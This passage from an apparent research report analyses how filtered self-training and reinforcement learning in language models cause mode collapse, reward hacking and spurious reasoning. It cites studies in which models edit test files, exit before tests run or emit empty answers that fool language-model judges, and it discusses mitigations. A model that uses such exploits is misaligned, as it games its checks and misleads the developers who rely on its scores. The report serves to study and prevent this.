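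Some training procedures increase both accuracy and coverage. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* reports higher pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. In its method, a teacher guided the models on problems near or beyond their limits, so new solutions came from outside the loop. Gurung and colleagues used no teacher in their main runs. Reinforcement learning with MaxRL's weights raised the original model's pass@64 on their hard programming problems from 21.9% to 29.3%. But the result depended on the starting point. For the model first trained on listed approaches, pass@64 on the two other benchmarks fell from 17.5% to 16.0%.

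### Rival explanations of collapse

A common explanation for the loss of variety is the direction of the KL divergence that training minimizes. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes the reverse divergence, from the trained model to the target distribution, as mode-seeking, meaning the model can settle on one good solution and ignore others with little penalty. The forward divergence, from the target to the model, is mode-covering because it heavily penalizes giving low probability to anything common in the target. Standard reinforcement learning corresponds to the reverse divergence. An M-step minimizes the forward one, so this explanation predicts that EM-style training should preserve more variety. However, supervised fine-tuning also minimizes the forward divergence and can still lose coverage, because the penalty protects only solutions that appear in the training data.

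In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) dispute the common explanation. Many reinforcement-learning methods penalize moving away from a reference model, usually the model before training. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that under common settings, including a weak penalty and equal rewards for correct answers, the best possible policy is already concentrated, whichever direction of KL the penalty uses, so even a perfect optimizer would collapse.

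The reverse-KL case has a simple solution. If π₀ is the reference model, r(z) the reward and β the strength of the penalty, the best policy is

π*(z) ∝ π₀(z) exp( r(z) / β ).

With a pass-or-fail reward, every correct solution gets the same factor, exp(1/β). The odds between A, B and C therefore stay at 6:3:1, as in the reference model, and as β approaches zero the policy approaches the posterior that exact EM would fit. Small differences in reward can change these odds much more. At β = 0.01, a reward advantage of 0.05 multiplies a solution's odds by about 148.

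*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the same kind of policy gives every action a probability above zero and concludes that the penalty prevents collapse. Both conclusions can be right, since a solution can have a probability above zero but so small that it may never appear in a sample. GX-Chen and colleagues address collapse by rescaling the rewards so that the best policy spreads its probability over all the high-reward solutions.

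*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the collapse to the objective of maximizing average reward. In this account, a KL penalty only opposes the collapse, and the remedy is to divide each outcome's reward by its probability. The GSM8K runs support part of this account, because GRPO and RLOO lost coverage without a KL penalty, so the penalty cannot be a necessary cause. Adding an entropy bonus, which directly rewards varied output, raised GRPO's pass@1024 by only 2.8 points.

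When rewards differ in size, average reward can also favour a safe solution over a rare but better one. In Ramasubramanian and colleagues' code-optimization test, for example, GRPO and RLOO settled on copying the original program. With TailRL, the best of 1,024 attempts made programs 7.7 times faster.

Small gradient steps can favour common solutions even when the rewards are equal. The following calculation, which is illustrative and not a published result, assumes a tabular model with one adjustable score per solution, exact gradients and plain gradient ascent on the success probability p(x). The model starts with correct solutions A, B and C at 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and treats all wrong attempts as one further option. Each step raises a correct solution's score in proportion to its current probability, so A gains on B and C. When the success probability reaches 90%, A accounts for about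 74% of correct attempts, B for 21% and C for 5%. At 99%, the shares are 88%, 10% and 2%. A complete EM refit would keep the shares at their starting values of 60%, 30% and 10%.

Ascending log p(x) follows the same path on a single problem, so MaxRL's weights would not prevent this. The weights affect which problems the model learns to solve. The step size affects which solutions it uses.

An experiment could separate this effect from drift and low-temperature sampling by using problems with several known solution methods and recording each method's share of the correct attempts. With many samples per problem, drift should almost vanish. If the common method still gained share at a temperature of 1, the developer could repeat the run, refitting the model completely in each round. If the gain then disappeared, small gradient steps would be the likely cause. If it persisted, the model's shared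 parameters or a preference for solutions that are easier to learn would be a better explanation.

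## When the filter accepts the wrong thing

The calculations on drift and memorisation assumed that the filter accepts only attempts the developer wants. Real filters check something easier to measure than the goal. A developer who wants working software may accept any patch that passes the tests. Every passing patch then counts as a success in EM, whether the model fixed the bug, returned the expected outputs without computing them, or edited the test file.

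### What counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking means passing the filter without doing what the developer meant the filter to measure. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, label each response by whether the filter accepts it and whether it is correct, and define a hack as an incorrect response that the filter accepts. If the filter never rejects a correct response, the acceptance rate is the probability of a correct response plus the probability of a hack. A training run shows reward hacking if acceptance rises between two points while correctness falls.

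A filter can make mistakes without being exploitable. Suppose it accepts every correct attempt and, at random, one wrong attempt in ten. A correct method still passes ten times as often as a wrong one, so its odds grow tenfold in each exact round. Random mistakes slow the loop down but give the model no pattern to imitate. An exploitable filter reliably accepts a particular kind of wrong attempt, which the model can learn to produce.

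Reward hacking also differs from spurious success, in which the final answer is right but the reasoning is invalid. In the bakery problem, a model that reaches 25 through two arithmetic mistakes that cancel out has succeeded spuriously. If the model instead writes only that its answer is correct, and a language model acting as the filter accepts the sample, it has hacked the filter.

### What the guarantee covers

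The argument that EM offers no protection against hacking has three premises:

1. An exact round of EM never lowers the training objective, which measures how often the filter accepts.
2. The filter accepts some attempts that do not meet the developer's goal.
3. Apart from the filter's decisions, neither the E-step nor the M-step uses any information about that goal.

The guarantee therefore covers only measured progress, not progress towards the goal. Moya and colleagues prove a stronger result for a fixed filter. They compare a case in which every accepted response is correct with one in which some are hacks, keeping the filter, starting model and training algorithm the same. The training record, including every sample, label and gradient, has the same distribution in both cases, so no monitor that uses only this record can distinguish them.

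*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured how far a judge's estimated error rate can fall below the true one. A 7-billion-parameter model answered grade-school mathematics problems, and a language-model judge checked the solutions without seeing the answer key. Whenever the judge rejected a solution, a stronger model replaced it, and the small model trained on the replacements. The judge's estimate stayed near 3% in every round, while the true error rate of the delivered answers ranged from 14% to 32%. This was one training run, and it is evidence only about how much error a developer can see, because the loop learned from corrections rather than accepted attempts and so didn't test how exploits spread.

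Correctness can rise even without a guarantee. Suppose a tabular model's attempts at one problem are 40% correct, 10% hacks (wrong attempts that the filter accepts) and 50% failures that the filter rejects. One exact round doubles correctness, leaving 80% correct attempts and 20% hacks, and later rounds change nothing. If the filter accepts every correct attempt, exact EM with a tabular model never lowers correctness on any problem. Correctness falls only when something favours hacks over correct solutions. The most obvious candidate is a strategy that works on many problems and passes the filter more reliably than genuine attempts to solve them.

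### An exploit that doubles every round

In this illustrative calculation, which is not a published result, a model has two strategies for any problem. In 99% of attempts it tries to solve the problem honestly, which passes the filter half the time. In the other 1% it uses an exploit that always passes. Training can change how often the model uses each strategy but not how well the strategy works. By the formula for repeated rounds, the exploit's odds double every round because it passes twice as often as the honest strategy.

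| Rounds | Attempts that use the exploit | Pass rate | Attempts that really solve the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 51.0% | 49.0% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 53.7% | 46.3% |
| 5 | 24.4% | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| 7 | 56.4% | 78.2% | 21.8% |
| 10 | 91.2% | 95.6% | 4.4% |

Each round, the pass rate rises and real success falls. Both change by only half a percentage point in the first round, which few evaluations would detect. An exploit that starts at one attempt in 10,000 takes 14 rounds instead of seven to make up most attempts.

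The crucial assumption is that honest skill stays fixed. If the model eliminated all its honest mistakes in one round, as a tabular model would, the exploit would stop growing at 2%. If the honest failure rate halves each round, from 50% to 25% to 12.5%, the exploit levels off at 3.4% and real success approaches 97%. If the failure rate falls by only a tenth each round, the exploit levels off at 78%. The outcome depends on whether honest skill improves before the exploit becomes common.

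If the model's skill stays fixed, any exploit that passes more often than honest work eventually takes over, and a higher starting share only makes this happen sooner. If skill improves, the starting share also affects the exploit's final share. For example, when the honest failure rate halves each round, an exploit that starts at 5% levels off at about 15% instead of 3.4%.

### Problems with no honest solution

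Some training problems cannot be solved honestly because the tests are wrong, part of the question is missing, or the answer key contains an error. Honest attempts at such a problem never pass, so the posterior consists entirely of exploits. If one attempt in a thousand uses an exploit, one exact EM round with a tabular model raises the share of exploits on that problem to 100%.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) trains models to hack on 103 coding problems whose tests are deliberately incorrect. A model can pass by ending the program before any test runs or by returning the expected outputs directly. The control is a version of the same environment with the loopholes patched.

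In an ordinary training set, the damage depends on how the loop weights problems and how many samples it draws. Suppose 100 of 1,000 problems have no honest solution, and the model uses an exploit on 1% of attempts at every problem. On the other 900, honest attempts pass half the time. With 16 samples per problem and all accepted attempts pooled, 2.2% of the training data are exploits. Giving equal weight to every problem with a success raises this to 3.6%. Keeping that weighting and drawing 256 samples per problem raises it to 11%, because most of the unsolvable problems now produce at least one exploit. Extra samples and extra weight, the remedies for hard problems on which every sample fails, therefore also bring in exploits from problems that have no honest solution.

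Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found this pattern in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts the model needed before the filter accepted one, then asked people to recheck the accepted responses. Of the responses accepted within two attempts, 28% were false positives. The share rose to 35% for three or four attempts and 49% for five to eight. Two language models that repeated the check found far fewer false positives but the same trend. Many of the false positives were probably lucky guesses rather than exploits. Either way, the rarer a correct solution is, the larger the share of accepted attempts that must be the filter's mistakes.

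### Thresholds that reward luck

A filter can also lead training astray by measuring the right quantity with the wrong cutoff. When attempts have numerical scores, a developer often keeps those above some threshold. Russo compares this proxy with a faithful filter that accepts each attempt with probability equal to its score, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The faithful filter's pass rate equals the average score, so raising one raises the other. In a given state, the two filters produce improvements in the true objective with the ratio

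gain with proxy / gain with faithful filter = √(Ĩ / I) × correlation.

Here Ĩ and I are the action-influence under the proxy and under the faithful filter. The correlation is between each action's advantage over the average under the true objective and its advantage under the proxy. A threshold that more sharply separates good actions from bad ones raises the first factor, so it can speed up improvement. If the actions that do best on the proxy do worst on the true objective, the correlation is negative and the update makes the model worse.

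Russo illustrates this with 100 options. One has an average score of 0.9, and its scores are rarely far from that. The other 99 average 0.5, but their scores cluster near 0 and 1. The initial policy picks all the options equally often. Moderately high thresholds improve the average score much more than the faithful filter does, but very high thresholds lower it.

A simplified version calculated for this report, which gives all 99 ordinary options the same score distribution, shows why. In one round, the faithful filter raises the best option's share from 1% to 1.8%. A threshold of 0.8 raises it to 3.0%, because the best option clears that threshold 92% of the time and the others 30% of the time. At a threshold of 0.99, the best option's share falls to 0.24%, because it clears the threshold only 1.5% of the time and the others 6.4%. Volatile options gain share without any attempt cheating,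 because they reach such a high score more often.

### Repeated training on preferred outputs

Preferences can also stand in for a pass-or-fail check. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, studied a loop in which users see K outputs, pick one, and the next model trains on the picks. A user picks output x with probability proportional to exp(r(x)), where r measures how much users like it. As K grows, one exact round approaches

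new probability of x ∝ old probability of x × exp(r(x)).

After t rounds the factor is exp(t r(x)). This solves the KL-penalised problem in the previous section with penalty strength β = 1/t, so each round weakens the implicit penalty for leaving the original model. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the expected value of exp(r) rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance, until only outputs with the highest reward remain. The theorem holds even if r measures preferences that nobody intended.

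Their image experiments show how an unintended preference can take over. In each of ten rounds, the model generated 50,000 small images in ten classes and trained on a selected 2,500 of them. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that an image showed an aeroplane, the model ended up producing almost only aeroplanes. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it considered most likely. This reward did not name a class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the class proportions became more and more unequal.

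Mixing in two real images for every curated one kept the proportions roughly even, while the reward still rose and then levelled off. Ferbach and colleagues also prove a limit on how far such a loop can move from its reference data, but the limit applies only when reference data make up a large share of the training data. When users choose among four outputs, that share must exceed three-quarters.

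Follow-up work has changed the assumptions about who selects the outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models users who come to prefer what they have already seen. Whichever output has an initial advantage can then come to dominate, but enough reference data gives the loop a single stable outcome. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) considers malicious curators and finds that adding a limited amount of real data does not protect the model.

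### Exploits that pass through a filtering stage

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) followed an exploit from filtered fine-tuning into reinforcement learning. Each task lists some numbers and asks for an expression that equals a target. The model writes its expression in one file, and a second file contains the test. The model can edit either file, so it could, for example, change the target or make the test always pass.

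Khalifa and colleagues collected 16,000 attempts from OpenAI's o4-mini model and kept the 15,599 that passed. About 1.2% of these were hacks. The model had sometimes cheated when it could not find a correct expression, as we would expect from the argument about unsolvable problems. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the accepted attempts and continued with GRPO, using the test result as the main reward. Training on another model's output is distillation rather than self-training, but the filter works the same way.

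After fine-tuning, the models almost never hacked. During reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80% to 90%, although neither learned to hack without the fine-tuning. In the final evaluation, the Qwen2.5 model hacked 96% of the time when it always chose the most likely token. Correct solutions became less common as hacks spread.

Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of hacks in a fine-tuning set of 2,000 examples. With Llama-3.2-3B, shares of 5%, 10% and 20% all led to a hacking rate of about 80%, and the larger shares reached it sooner. This resembles the calculation with fixed skill. With Qwen2.5-3B, the hacking rate leveled off at about 19% for the 5% share and roughly 50% for the other two. This fits the version in which honest skill improves and the starting share affects the final level. Both comparisons rest only on the shape of the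 curves, because nobody measured each strategy's acceptance rate over time.

Llama-3.1-8B was trained on the same contaminated data but almost never hacked during reinforcement learning. It may have quickly become better at solving the tasks honestly, or it may have sampled the exploit too rarely to learn from it. In either case, the calculation, which assumes fixed skill and unlimited samples, would have been wrong about this model.

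### Which exploit wins

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) is the closest test of the growth formula. Language-model judges sometimes accept responses that contain no answer, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Lyu and colleagues measured how often each of seven judges accepted 14 such patterns. The model they wanted to train produced these patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so they first fine-tuned it briefly on examples that included them, with each pattern making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They then trained the model with GRPO for 300 steps, using a judge's verdict as the only reward.

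A pattern's exposure, calculated before training, is its starting frequency multiplied by its acceptance rate. At least one pattern took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern to take hold had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six. After one round, the formula for repeated rounds ranks patterns in the same order as exposure does.

Under the formula, the option with the highest acceptance rate eventually becomes the most common. Suppose one exploit starts out four times as common as another but passes the filter 61% of the time, while the other passes 90% of the time. The formula predicts that the second will overtake the first in four exact rounds. Lyu and colleagues tested two pairs of patterns with roughly this balance, in two runs each. The more common pattern took hold first in all four runs, and the better-accepted one had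 replaced it by the end of three. In the fourth, the better-accepted pattern disappeared from the model's outputs before it could catch up, which can happen when there are few samples.

Lyu and colleagues found that onset time was inversely proportional to exposure, so a pattern with half the exposure took about twice as long to take hold. This does not match repeated exact rounds. In the doubling calculation, an exploit that starts out 100 times rarer takes only twice as long to dominate. Small gradient steps can explain the observed timing, because they favour common strategies, just as they favoured solution A over B and C. The exploit's share then grows at a rate proportional to its square, so the time to onset is inversely proportional to the starting share. Rare exploits should therefore take much longer to spread in this kind of reinforcement learning than in a loop that refits the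 model completely each round.

Exploits also took hold more often on harder problems. They did so in 12 of 21 planted runs on problems the model had initially solved once or twice in eight attempts, and in none of the 12 on problems it had solved five to seven times. Honest accuracy was about 17% on the hard set and 76% on the easy one. At those rates, the odds of an exploit that always passes would grow about sixfold per exact round on the hard problems and by a third on the easy ones. The results match the predicted direction, but in an exact loop with fixed skill, exploits would grow slowly on the easy problems rather than not at all.

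### Hacking during reinforcement learning on reasoning and code

In the language-model experiment by Moya and colleagues, correct responses almost disappeared. The model had to replace digits according to a set of rules, but the filter checked only the last two digits. Each prompt also contained a hint with only the last two digits right, so copying it was a hack that passed the filter. Moya and colleagues first fine-tuned a small Qwen2 model on equal numbers of correct responses and hacks, along with some failures. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the filter accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

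The filter gave hacks and correct responses the same reward, so exact EM with a tabular model would have kept their ratio constant. Moya and colleagues attribute such changes in the ratio to shared parameters. An update that makes correct responses more likely than failures can increase the probability of hacks even more, and as hacks become more common, they contribute more to the next update. In their simpler simulations, correctness fell from the start when hacks made up 50% of accepted responses, rose and then fell when they made up 30%, and kept rising when they made up 10%.

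Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) report in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* that when mathematics problems hid the correct answer in a problem ID, hacks exceeded 90% after only about 20 steps of reinforcement learning. Training accuracy rose sharply, but accuracy on test problems did not.

Coding runs do not always end in nearly universal hacking. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), training on easier problems slowed the spread of hacking and lowered its final rate. Extending those runs from 400 to 800 steps left the hacking rates almost unchanged, so the easier problems did more than delay hacking. The calculation with fixed skill predicts that the exploit would continue towards 100%. A plateau makes more sense if honest attempts became reliable enough to remove the exploit's advantage.

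Loopholes of this kind also turn up in large training projects without anyone planting them. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports 305 fixes across 114 collections of training tasks during one run. Some coding tasks exposed the official solution in the project's version history, and others revealed the names of hidden tests. One collection lacked programs that 982 of its tasks needed, and another included problems with empty statements. Leaked answers make exploits easier to find, and broken tasks may leave the model no honest way to pass.

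### Better filters

According to the growth formula, hacks become rarer as long as they pass the filter less often than honest attempts do, so the filter does not have to catch every hack. In the doubling example, catching half the hacks would keep them at 1% of attempts, and catching 80% would cut their odds by 60% each round. On problems that the model solves honestly 10% of the time, the filter would have to catch 90% of hacks to keep their share from growing. The checks therefore need to be strictest on the hardest problems.

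A more capable model can also be harder to check. Rajput and colleagues found that the same judge accepted 12% of the wrong answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 55% of those from a 14-billion-parameter model. Stronger judges accepted far fewer wrong answers on harder problems, but the one examined in detail also rejected many correct answers.

When Khalifa and colleagues deleted all hacks from the fine-tuning data in the Countdown experiment, hacking stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning, and real success reached about 78%, the highest of any condition. They also tried lowering the reward for detected hacks during reinforcement learning, which kept hacking below 20% and let real success continue to improve. In a coding environment where the model could edit the evaluator, *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports that doubling the strength of one penalty cut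 the hacking rate from 84.0% to 24.9%, and that stronger penalties added little further benefit.

Wang and colleagues built an additional filter for hacks that look like ordinary reasoning. For each attempt, they compute the direction in which training on it would move the model's weights. They sort these directions into two clusters, then label each cluster by inspecting 16 examples. When they used the resulting score to choose samples for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, hacking fell and real performance improved, but some gap remained with a model trained without loopholes.

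Closing known loopholes helps, but another exploit may then take over. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), hardening the environment cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without measurably reducing task success. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) reports that patches to agent benchmarks nearly always stopped the original exploit, but only four patches cut the hacking rate by more than half once an automated attacker could look for new exploits. Repeated patching made two of four better-designed benchmarks unhackable within three rounds. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) used a similar procedure, rerunning an agent that searched for exploits until it found none. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern in four runs, another took hold in each, and exposure correctly predicted the new pattern in three of the four.

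Spot checks can work where a complete filter would be too expensive. Moya and colleagues used the true labels of accepted responses to push the model away from hacks. Correctness on test prompts reached 97.2% when they checked every accepted response and 95.2% when they checked a quarter of them. But accurate labels may not be enough if the developer changes the prompt between sampling and training, as the experiment with the deleted system prompt showed.

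### Fewer impossible problems, smaller moves and fewer rounds

If a problem has no honest solution, any accepted attempt at it is an exploit, so dropping such problems removes only exploits from the training data. But they are hard to tell apart from problems that are merely difficult, because the model may fail every honest attempt at both. The results with easier datasets suggest that selecting problems cautiously reduces hacking, but it also removes the problems the model could learn the most from. A developer could instead inspect accepted attempts by hand whenever the first accepted attempt at a problem comes after many failures.

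Rao and colleagues offer some evidence for making fewer attempts per problem. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on pairs of accepted and rejected responses rather than on accepted responses alone. Raising the number of attempts per problem from 2 to 16 tripled the number of pairs but lowered the average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 21.7 to 20.7. The drop is small, and the added pairs differed from the original ones in more than their share of false positives.

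Staying close to the base model slows both exploits and honest improvement. With the two strategies in the doubling example, the best policy uses the exploit 7% of the time under a KL penalty of strength β = 0.25, and 60% of the time at β = 0.1. The penalty does not separate changes the developer wants from those the developer doesn't, and Moya and colleagues prove that no method using only the policy and the filter can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct responses. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Deng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) restricted updates to directions learned from clean training, which delayed the exploitation of shortcuts and better preserved task performance. Outside information about which changes are safe can therefore make such a restriction more selective.

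Reference data can hold an exploit at a stable level, but keeping that level low takes a lot of data. In the doubling example, if 1% of attempts in a fixed reference set use the exploit and that set makes up three-quarters of the training data each round, the exploit levels off at 1.5%. It levels off at 7% if the reference set makes up half of the training data, and at 51% if it makes up a quarter. Restarting from the base model each round would not limit the exploit in this way if the refit is complete.

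In the calculation, stopping early limits the exploit, which makes up 2% of attempts after one round and 91% after ten. But the pass rate rises fastest as the exploit takes over, so a developer who judges progress by the pass rate has the strongest reason to continue at that point. Later training can also amplify the few hacks that a single filtered round lets through, as reinforcement learning did in the Countdown experiment.

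## Right answers from wrong reasoning

Even when it works as intended, a filter that checks only final answers can admit spurious successes, samples that reach the right answer by luck or an invalid method. These matter because fine-tuning on them teaches the model to reason the same way on new problems. They do no harm on the training problems, since the developer already knows those answers.

### What the answers cannot settle

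Suppose the model reasons validly in 40% of its attempts at the bakery problem, and in another 10% it reaches the correct answer, 25, through mistakes that cancel out. Exact EM with a tabular model treats these spurious successes the same way it treated hacks, so after one round 80% of the rationales are valid and 20% are spurious. The success probability p(x) is now 1, so log p(x) is at its maximum, zero.

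A model that wrote only valid rationales would also score zero, as would one that wrote only spurious rationales. The split between the two kinds is therefore unidentified, like the split between solutions A, B and C, except that those solutions were all correct. Here the answer key cannot separate good reasoning from bad, and EM keeps the two in their initial 4:1 ratio. Drawing more samples would only give a more precise estimate of that ratio.

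### How many accepted rationales are valid

Let v be the probability that an attempt reasons validly, and assume that valid reasoning always reaches the listed answer. Let e be the probability that an invalid attempt reaches it anyway. By Bayes' rule,

valid share of accepted attempts = v / [ v + (1 − v) e ].

| Valid reasoning (v) | Invalid attempts that hit the answer (e) | Success probability | Valid share of accepted attempts |
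|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 32.5% | 31% |
| 10% | 1% | 10.9% | 92% |
| 1% | 1% | 2.0% | 50% |
| 1% | 25% | 25.8% | 4% |

An e of 25% corresponds to guessing among four choices. At the same reasoning ability, most of a model's accepted rationales are valid when the answer is a hard-to-guess number, but most are invalid when the answer is a letter. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a report on training a medical reasoning model, calls this a fundamental difficulty with multiple-choice medical questions, since the model could reach the correct letter through illogical or factually wrong reasoning.

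Success rates on multiple-choice questions also overstate how much the model understands. If the model answers a four-choice question correctly 26% of the time, nearly all of those successes are guesses, even though the rate suggests a moderately difficult problem. A developer who can estimate e, the chance that invalid reasoning reaches the right answer, can correct for this by calculating the share of samples with valid reasoning, v = (p(x) − e) / (1 − e). If the success rate is 40% and e is 25%, v is 20%, so half of the accepted rationales are valid.

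When e stays at 1%, the valid share falls from 92% to 50% as v, the rate of valid reasoning, falls from 10% to 1%. The log-likelihood gives the most weight to problems with rare successes, so it gives extra weight to the least trustworthy data. Pooling the accepted attempts from one problem at each rate gives a training set that is 85% valid, and weighting the two problems equally lowers this to 71%. This pattern fits the human recheck by Rao and colleagues, which found more false positives where the model had needed more attempts.

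### Lucky guesses and reliable shortcuts

What happens in later rounds depends on how much the problems have in common. The calculations here are illustrative, not published results.

A tabular model treats every problem separately. On the four-choice problem with v = 10%, it learns to reproduce all the accepted attempts, including the lucky guesses. Repeating the text of a lucky guess always gives the same correct letter, so every later attempt passes and the valid share stays at 31%.

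Now suppose the model has to use one mix of strategies for all problems. It can reason, which always works, or guess, which works a quarter of the time. Each round multiplies the odds of reasoning by four, so the valid share rises from 10% to 31%, 64% and then 88%. A guess that succeeds on one problem usually fails on the next, so checking many answers together can reveal guessing that checking any one answer would miss.

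A shortcut is an invalid method that reliably gives the right answer, such as picking the longest option on a test where the correct answers tend to be longer. If the shortcut works on every training problem, selecting for correct answers cannot remove it. The shortcut can even displace valid reasoning that sometimes gives a wrong answer. In the next table, valid reasoning passes 90% of the time, the shortcut always passes, and guessing passes 25% of the time.

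| Rounds | Valid reasoning | Shortcut | Guessing | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 39% |
| 1 | 23% | 26% | 51% | 59% |
| 3 | 39% | 54% | 7% | 91% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% | 0% | 97% |

The share of rationales with valid reasoning rises while guessing is the main alternative, then falls once the guesses are gone, even though the pass rate rises throughout. A developer who inspected the rationales after three rounds would see a large improvement in reasoning and might reasonably expect it to continue.

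### Programs inferred from answers alone

Researchers in semantic parsing faced this problem before language models wrote rationales, because they trained systems to write programs using only the correct result as supervision. Like a rationale, the program is a latent variable, but a computer can run it again on different data.

Pasupat and Liang (2016), in *Inferring Logical Forms From Denotations*, studied questions about Wikipedia tables. For one table of an athlete's results, the question is where the athlete last finished first, and the answer is Thailand. A correct program finds the last row with a first place and returns its venue. Another program returns the venue from the row with the largest time, which also happens to be Thailand. Their search found an average of about 25,000 programs per question that returned the right answer.

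To remove the spurious programs, they shuffled the cells to create altered tables and asked crowd workers to answer the same question on the five tables where the candidate programs disagreed most informatively. A program that relied on a coincidence in the original table would usually give a wrong answer on an altered one. This ruled out 92.1% of the spurious programs, but in 11.3% of the examples, errors and ambiguities in the workers' answers eliminated every candidate. Tolerating one disagreement with the workers' answers reduced that figure to 3%, but then the checks removed only 78% of the spurious programs.

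The altered tables work because they add observations on which the programs differ. Changing the training algorithm cannot add such information, but it can change which of the equally successful programs the model is more likely to generate. Two later papers changed this in opposite ways.

Guu and colleagues worked with instructions for rearranging a scene, such as one to move the man in the yellow hat. A spurious program gets the right result by moving the person in the red shirt, who is the same man. On average, at least 1,600 programs per example gave the right result, but almost none of them matched the instruction's meaning. An untrained model gave short programs a much higher probability than long ones. If a spurious program starts out 100 times as likely as the correct one, it gets about 99% of their combined gradient weight under both expected reward and marginal likelihood (the probability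 of the answer summed over all programs).

Their remedy was to raise each program's posterior probability to a power β between 0 and 1 and rescale. At β = 0, all successful programs found for an example get equal weight. On the scenes with people, this setting raised accuracy on sequences of five instructions from 33.5% to 42.4%, but in another domain it lowered accuracy from 34.3% to 23.5%. Equal weighting can help even when most of the programs are spurious because, as Guu and colleagues point out, a correct reading of "yellow hat" recurs across many examples. Spurious readings follow no consistent pattern, so their effects on the gradient may cancel.

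But a spurious habit can also be consistent across examples. A model trained on marginal likelihood with ordinary beam search, which keeps only the highest-scoring partial programs, learned to refer to people by their position in the row. On test examples, it still did this and never used the hats and shirts that the instructions mentioned. Because every person has a position, this habit can always produce some successful program during training, so averaging over examples does not remove it.

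In *A Discrete Hard EM Approach for Weakly Supervised Question Answering*, Min, Chen and colleagues (2019) give the example of a question that asks how much longer one football player's longest field goal was than another's. The answer is 4 yards, and the correct equation is 40 − 36, but 41 − 37 and 10 − 6 also give 4 using numbers from the passage. They note that a model can maximize marginal likelihood by putting high probability on any subset of such equations. Hard EM trains on only the most probable equation instead of spreading weight across them. Across six question-answering datasets, it beat earlier methods by 2 to 10 percentage points.

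The two remedies suit different starting points. Guu and colleagues trained from random parameters, when the model's ranking of programs mostly reflected their length. Min and colleagues started from strong existing models and listed the possible solutions in advance, with a median of one to five per question. Trusting the model's top-ranked solution does harm unless that solution is probably right. Guu and colleagues suggest raising β towards 1 as the model improves. For language-model rationales, hard EM also has the drawback of discarding other valid solutions.

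### How often accepted reasoning is invalid

People have to read the solutions to measure well how often right answers come from wrong reasoning. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had annotators check solutions step by step. They counted a solution with the right answer as a false positive if it skipped essential steps, misapplied a rule, miscalculated or misunderstood a concept. They ignored minor slips that did not affect the answer. False positives appeared in every kind of model and benchmark they examined, and search methods that used more computation on each problem did not remove them. GPT-4o and two large open models were poor at finding the same errors.

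Automatic measurements of flawed reasoning call for some caution. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a judge and found flawed reasoning in 20% to 40% of the correct attempts by three other models. The flaws were most common on problems that the models rarely solved, as the base-rate formula predicts. During reinforcement learning on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, accuracy rose steadily but the share of correct attempts with flawed reasoning stayed near 30%.

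If all the flawed attempts were lucky guesses, selection should have reduced the share of correct answers that came from flawed reasoning. That share could have failed to fall because some shortcuts work reliably, or because the mix of solved problems changed. Newly solved problems bring in a larger proportion of flawed successes, which could offset improvement on older problems. Tracking the share on a fixed set of problems would help separate these explanations.

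Other evidence is more favourable. In *Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (2025), reinforcement learning on final answers reduced a 7-billion-parameter model's mistakes in deriving probabilities, copying numbers and doing arithmetic, generally by more than fine-tuning on worked reasoning did. A language model counted the errors here too. In such calculations, most mistakes probably change the final number, so e is low and the answer is a fairly good test of the steps.

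Phan and colleagues also saw right answers with wrong reasons during TRICE training, but report that these did not seem to prevent improvement on most tasks. They suggest that their starting model could already write good rationales. This fits the formula, since at v = 50% even four-choice questions would yield 80% valid rationales. STaR had used greedy decoding partly to avoid accepting bad rationales, which may have mattered more for its weaker model. Phan and colleagues measured only whether the answers were right, so their result shows that accuracy can improve despite spurious successes, but not whether the reasoning improved.

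A valid rationale may also have little to do with how the model chose its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by cutting rationales short at successive tokens and measuring how much the probability of the final answer changes. If the probability hardly changes, the model had effectively settled on the answer before it began writing. The paper also tests whether a second model reaches the same answer from the rationale alone as it does from the rationale and the question together.

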